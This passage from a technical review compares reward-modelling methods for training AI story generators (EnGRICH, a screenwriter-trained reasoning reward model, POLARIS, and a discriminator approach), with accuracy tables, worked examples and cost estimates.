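The model trained only on votes is eight points more accurate than *EnGRICH* on forum stories but eleven points less accurate on machine-written answers. Even the untrained Gemma 3 does better than the vote-trained model on those answers. The comparison is not controlled, since the models differ in size and design, and LM Arena contains many kinds of creative request. But it shows that a model's accuracy on votes can be a poor guide to its accuracy on machine text.

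The critique training helped mainly on the machine-written pairs. Direct training on the preferences did almost as well as *EnGRICH* on LitBench but was 3.5 points behind on LM Arena. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, showed a similar pattern, gaining 2.9 points over the untrained model on LitBench and 5.7 on LM Arena. Li and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the LitBench pairs, which would show what the votes contribute.

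They also used the reward model to train a generator, but on general prompts, not stories. After 100 steps, this generator did better on three general benchmarks than generators trained with the competing reward models.

### A reward model that reasons about stories

Written reasoning made the LitBench reward model less accurate. *Rewarding Creativity* reports that it made a model trained on the judgements of professional screenwriters more accurate. The task in that paper is to continue a story, given character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next.

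The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of continuations labelled by screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair twice, with the continuations in a different order each time. The researchers kept only the analyses whose verdicts were the same in both orders and matched the screenwriter's choice, which left about 1,400 for the first stage of training. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct verdicts on the remaining screenwriter pairs and on extra pairs labelled by several language models. They used an extra pair only if all those language models agreed on it in both orders.

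The second stage also weights verdicts by their correctness and the model's confidence. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers count one and a half times as much as usual, and confident correct answers count half as much. The researchers estimate confidence from how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

The table gives accuracies on 500 further pairs that screenwriters labelled.

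| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning reward model (32 billion parameters) | 68.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 60.0% |
| Bradley–Terry model on the same base model | 54.1% |

The sampling error is about four points in either direction, so the reasoning model's lead over the Bradley–Terry model is real, but the Bradley–Terry model may be no better than guessing. The Bradley–Terry model had learned from screenwriters and language models, not from votes, so its weak result is not evidence against vote-trained models. It was also an easier baseline to beat than LitBench's Bradley–Terry model, which reached 78% on its own test. Screenwriters' choices may also be easier for a model to explain than forum votes.

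A model that only compares pairs can't score a single story, so the researchers converted its comparisons into rewards. For each prompt, they picked one rollout at random as the reference and gave every other rollout +1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it lost. Suppose the true order of the four dragon stories, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. If B is the reference, A gets +1 while C and D both get −1, although C is better than D. If A is the reference, the other three all get −1. For a group of 16, the method needs 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but each reward contains little information.

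People compared the trained generator's continuations with those of other models for 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A generator trained with the Bradley–Terry model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Another comparison used two generators that differed only in their reward model. Both were trained with extra weight on certain verdicts, but one learned from the reasoning model and the other from the Bradley–Terry model. People preferred the stories from the first in 62.7% of comparisons, which is direct evidence that a better reward model can produce a better story generator.

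The improvement may depend on conditions that few developers can match. The generator had 72 billion parameters and had already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story text. The outlines also limit how far a policy can stray, which makes it less likely to collapse as it did on LitBench, where nearly every story became a space saga. The extra training pairs all come from cases where several language models agreed, so if those models all overrate some machine cliché, the labels would reinforce it.

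### A rubric and a human story in every group

Rajendhran and colleagues dropped the trained reward model for POLARIS. They worry that such a model goes stale, and they object that it reduces several qualities to one number. Gemini 3 Flash scores the stories instead, using the rubric described earlier. Such a judge can still make mistakes on unfamiliar stories, but its knowledge isn't limited to a fixed set of voted pairs, and developers can rewrite the rubric without collecting new preferences.

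The training also puts a human story into each group. For every prompt, the generator writes five stories, and a published human story for the same prompt becomes the sixth member. The same judge scores all six. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the five machine stories only, and the advantage of the human story, with score r*, is

A* = α × (r* − μ) / σ

where α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

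Suppose the five machine stories score 0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.44 and 0.42, and the human story scores 0.60. The machine scores have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 0.028. The best machine story has an advantage of 1.4, and the human story has an advantage of about 2.0 after multiplication by 0.4. Training therefore pushes the generator harder towards the human story than towards its own best story.

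Group comparison alone can't correct a fault that every story shares, but the human story can help. If all five machine stories feature a lighthouse keeper called Elias, the human story probably doesn't, so making the human story more likely moves the generator away from him. But if the judge scores the human story below the machine average, that story's advantage is negative and training pushes the generator away from human prose.

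Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 stories from 100 anthologies. GPT-5.4, which was not used in training, then scored new stories with the same rubric. Totals can be negative. The table also shows the average score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which uses different prompts and criteria.

| Version | Rubric score, all lengths | Rubric score, 8,000–12,000 words requested | EQ-Bench Creative Writing |
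|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without the human story | 49.7 | 37.7 | 69.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with the human story | 52.1 | 44.1 | 70.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the judge and rubric. The human story adds 2.4 points overall and 6.4 points when the prompt asks for a very long story, although no training story exceeded 4,000 words. On EQ-Bench it adds only 0.6. Each version comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The version that imitated human stories directly became much worse, so exposure to good fiction is not enough to make a generator write well.

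Two people also rated 60 texts by POLARIS and two Qwen models without knowing which model wrote each one. POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the original Qwen model, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% interval from 55% to 80%. It did about as well as a Qwen model three times its size. The two raters agreed only moderately. The prompts came from general writing benchmarks and included a request for background for a paper on a supermarket management system, so this is only partly a test of fiction.

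They also complained of heavy language, too much jargon, contradictory details and confusing transitions, so the rubric didn't remove these faults even though it penalised overwrought prose and incoherence. No one used readers to compare the versions with and without the human story, so the evidence for that part of the method comes entirely from language-model judges.

The human stories came from anthologies, not a forum. A developer could replace them in the group with highly voted forum stories, using votes to choose examples rather than to train a scorer.

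### Imitating stories that readers liked

*Right in the Right Way* does use votes, but only to choose its examples, the 25,000 high-scoring WritingPrompts stories mentioned earlier. No pair records that one story beat another, and a story just above the cut-off counts as much as the most popular one.

The method trains two models together. The generator writes stories, and the other model, called a discriminator, learns to tell them from the human examples. The generator's reward is

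reward = w × D

where w is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the story to the human story for the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the story. A story earns a high reward only if it wins the comparison and also looks human.

Because the discriminator keeps learning during training, it can respond to habits that a fixed reward model can't detect. If ρ is the share of human stories with some feature and π is the share of the generator's stories with it, a perfect discriminator that sees only this feature gives

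D = ρ / (ρ + π)

The table applies this to the earlier example of a narrator who turns out to be dead, assuming that 2% of human stories use the twist.

| Share of the generator's stories with the twist | D for a story with the twist | D for a story without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| one third | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.71 |

The same story loses almost all its reward as the twist spreads, and recovers it once the twist becomes rare again. Unlike a vote-trained reward model, the discriminator rewards the generator for using the twist as often as the human writers did, even if readers would prefer it more or less often.

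The discriminator reads short descriptions of the stories, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so that it doesn't rely on superficial differences such as verbosity or formatting. However, it can't penalise a habit that the descriptions omit. If they outlined the plot but left out the characters' names, for example, it would be unable to penalise overuse of the name Elara.

The generator was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on the human stories. The full method raised its win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. At 50%, the judge would have chosen the generator's stories as often as the human ones, so the generator remained far behind. Training on the judge's verdicts alone also raised the win rate but made the stories less varied and less like the human ones. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories human-like but gave a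 lower win rate.

GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone, pacing and amount of dialogue, to measure their variety. The labels can show that a generator keeps to one genre, but not that it uses the same phrase in every story. It is also unclear how much the votes contributed, which could be tested by training another generator on randomly chosen forum stories instead of popular ones.

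### Costs and tests with human readers

The repairs depend on very different kinds of human work, and some have had much stronger tests than others.

| Method | Human work behind the training data | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward | Existing stories and reader counts, with small spot checks | Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises |
| WQRM | Professional edits of 1,282 paragraphs | Nine experienced writers |
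| *EnGRICH* | 12,000 existing written critiques and other existing preferences | Existing human preferences, with no new readers |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters' choices on more than 4,000 pairs | People compared stories for 300 prompts |
| POLARIS | 1,388 published stories | Two people rated 60 texts by three models |
| *Right in the Right Way* | 25,000 highly voted forum stories | GPT-5.5, for the win rates |

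People judged the texts that StoryReward and WQRM selected, while for *Rewarding Creativity* and POLARIS they judged the output of a trained generator. Only *Rewarding Creativity* includes a human comparison of generators that differed only in their reward model.

Rajendhran and colleagues give the clearest account of costs. One POLARIS run used four graphics processors for about 48 hours and cost roughly $400, plus about $60 for the judge. If the batch size of eight refers to prompts, the judge scored about 7,700 stories, at less than a cent each. At that price, scoring the 102,400 stories in the reward-only LitBench run would cost about $800. A vote-trained reward model avoids that fee, but the fee is small compared with the cost of training a large generator.

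Human labels cost more. Xia and colleagues spent about $10,000 on annotating StoryRMB, including software, or nearly $9 for each of the 1,133 sets. Each set has four stories of about 3,000 words each. *EnGRICH* reuses old labels instead of collecting new ones, but its training used 32 graphics processors.

A better test of transfer would cost much less than most of the repairs. By the earlier estimate, 12 readers for each of about 175 pairs of machine stories would be enough to measure a scorer's agreement with readers to within three points. If reading a pair takes five minutes, that is 175 hours of work, or $2,100 at the $12 an hour that Fein and colleagues paid. The same readers' choices could be used to test the LitBench model, StoryReward, WQRM and a rubric-guided judge, as long as no single scorer selected the pairs.
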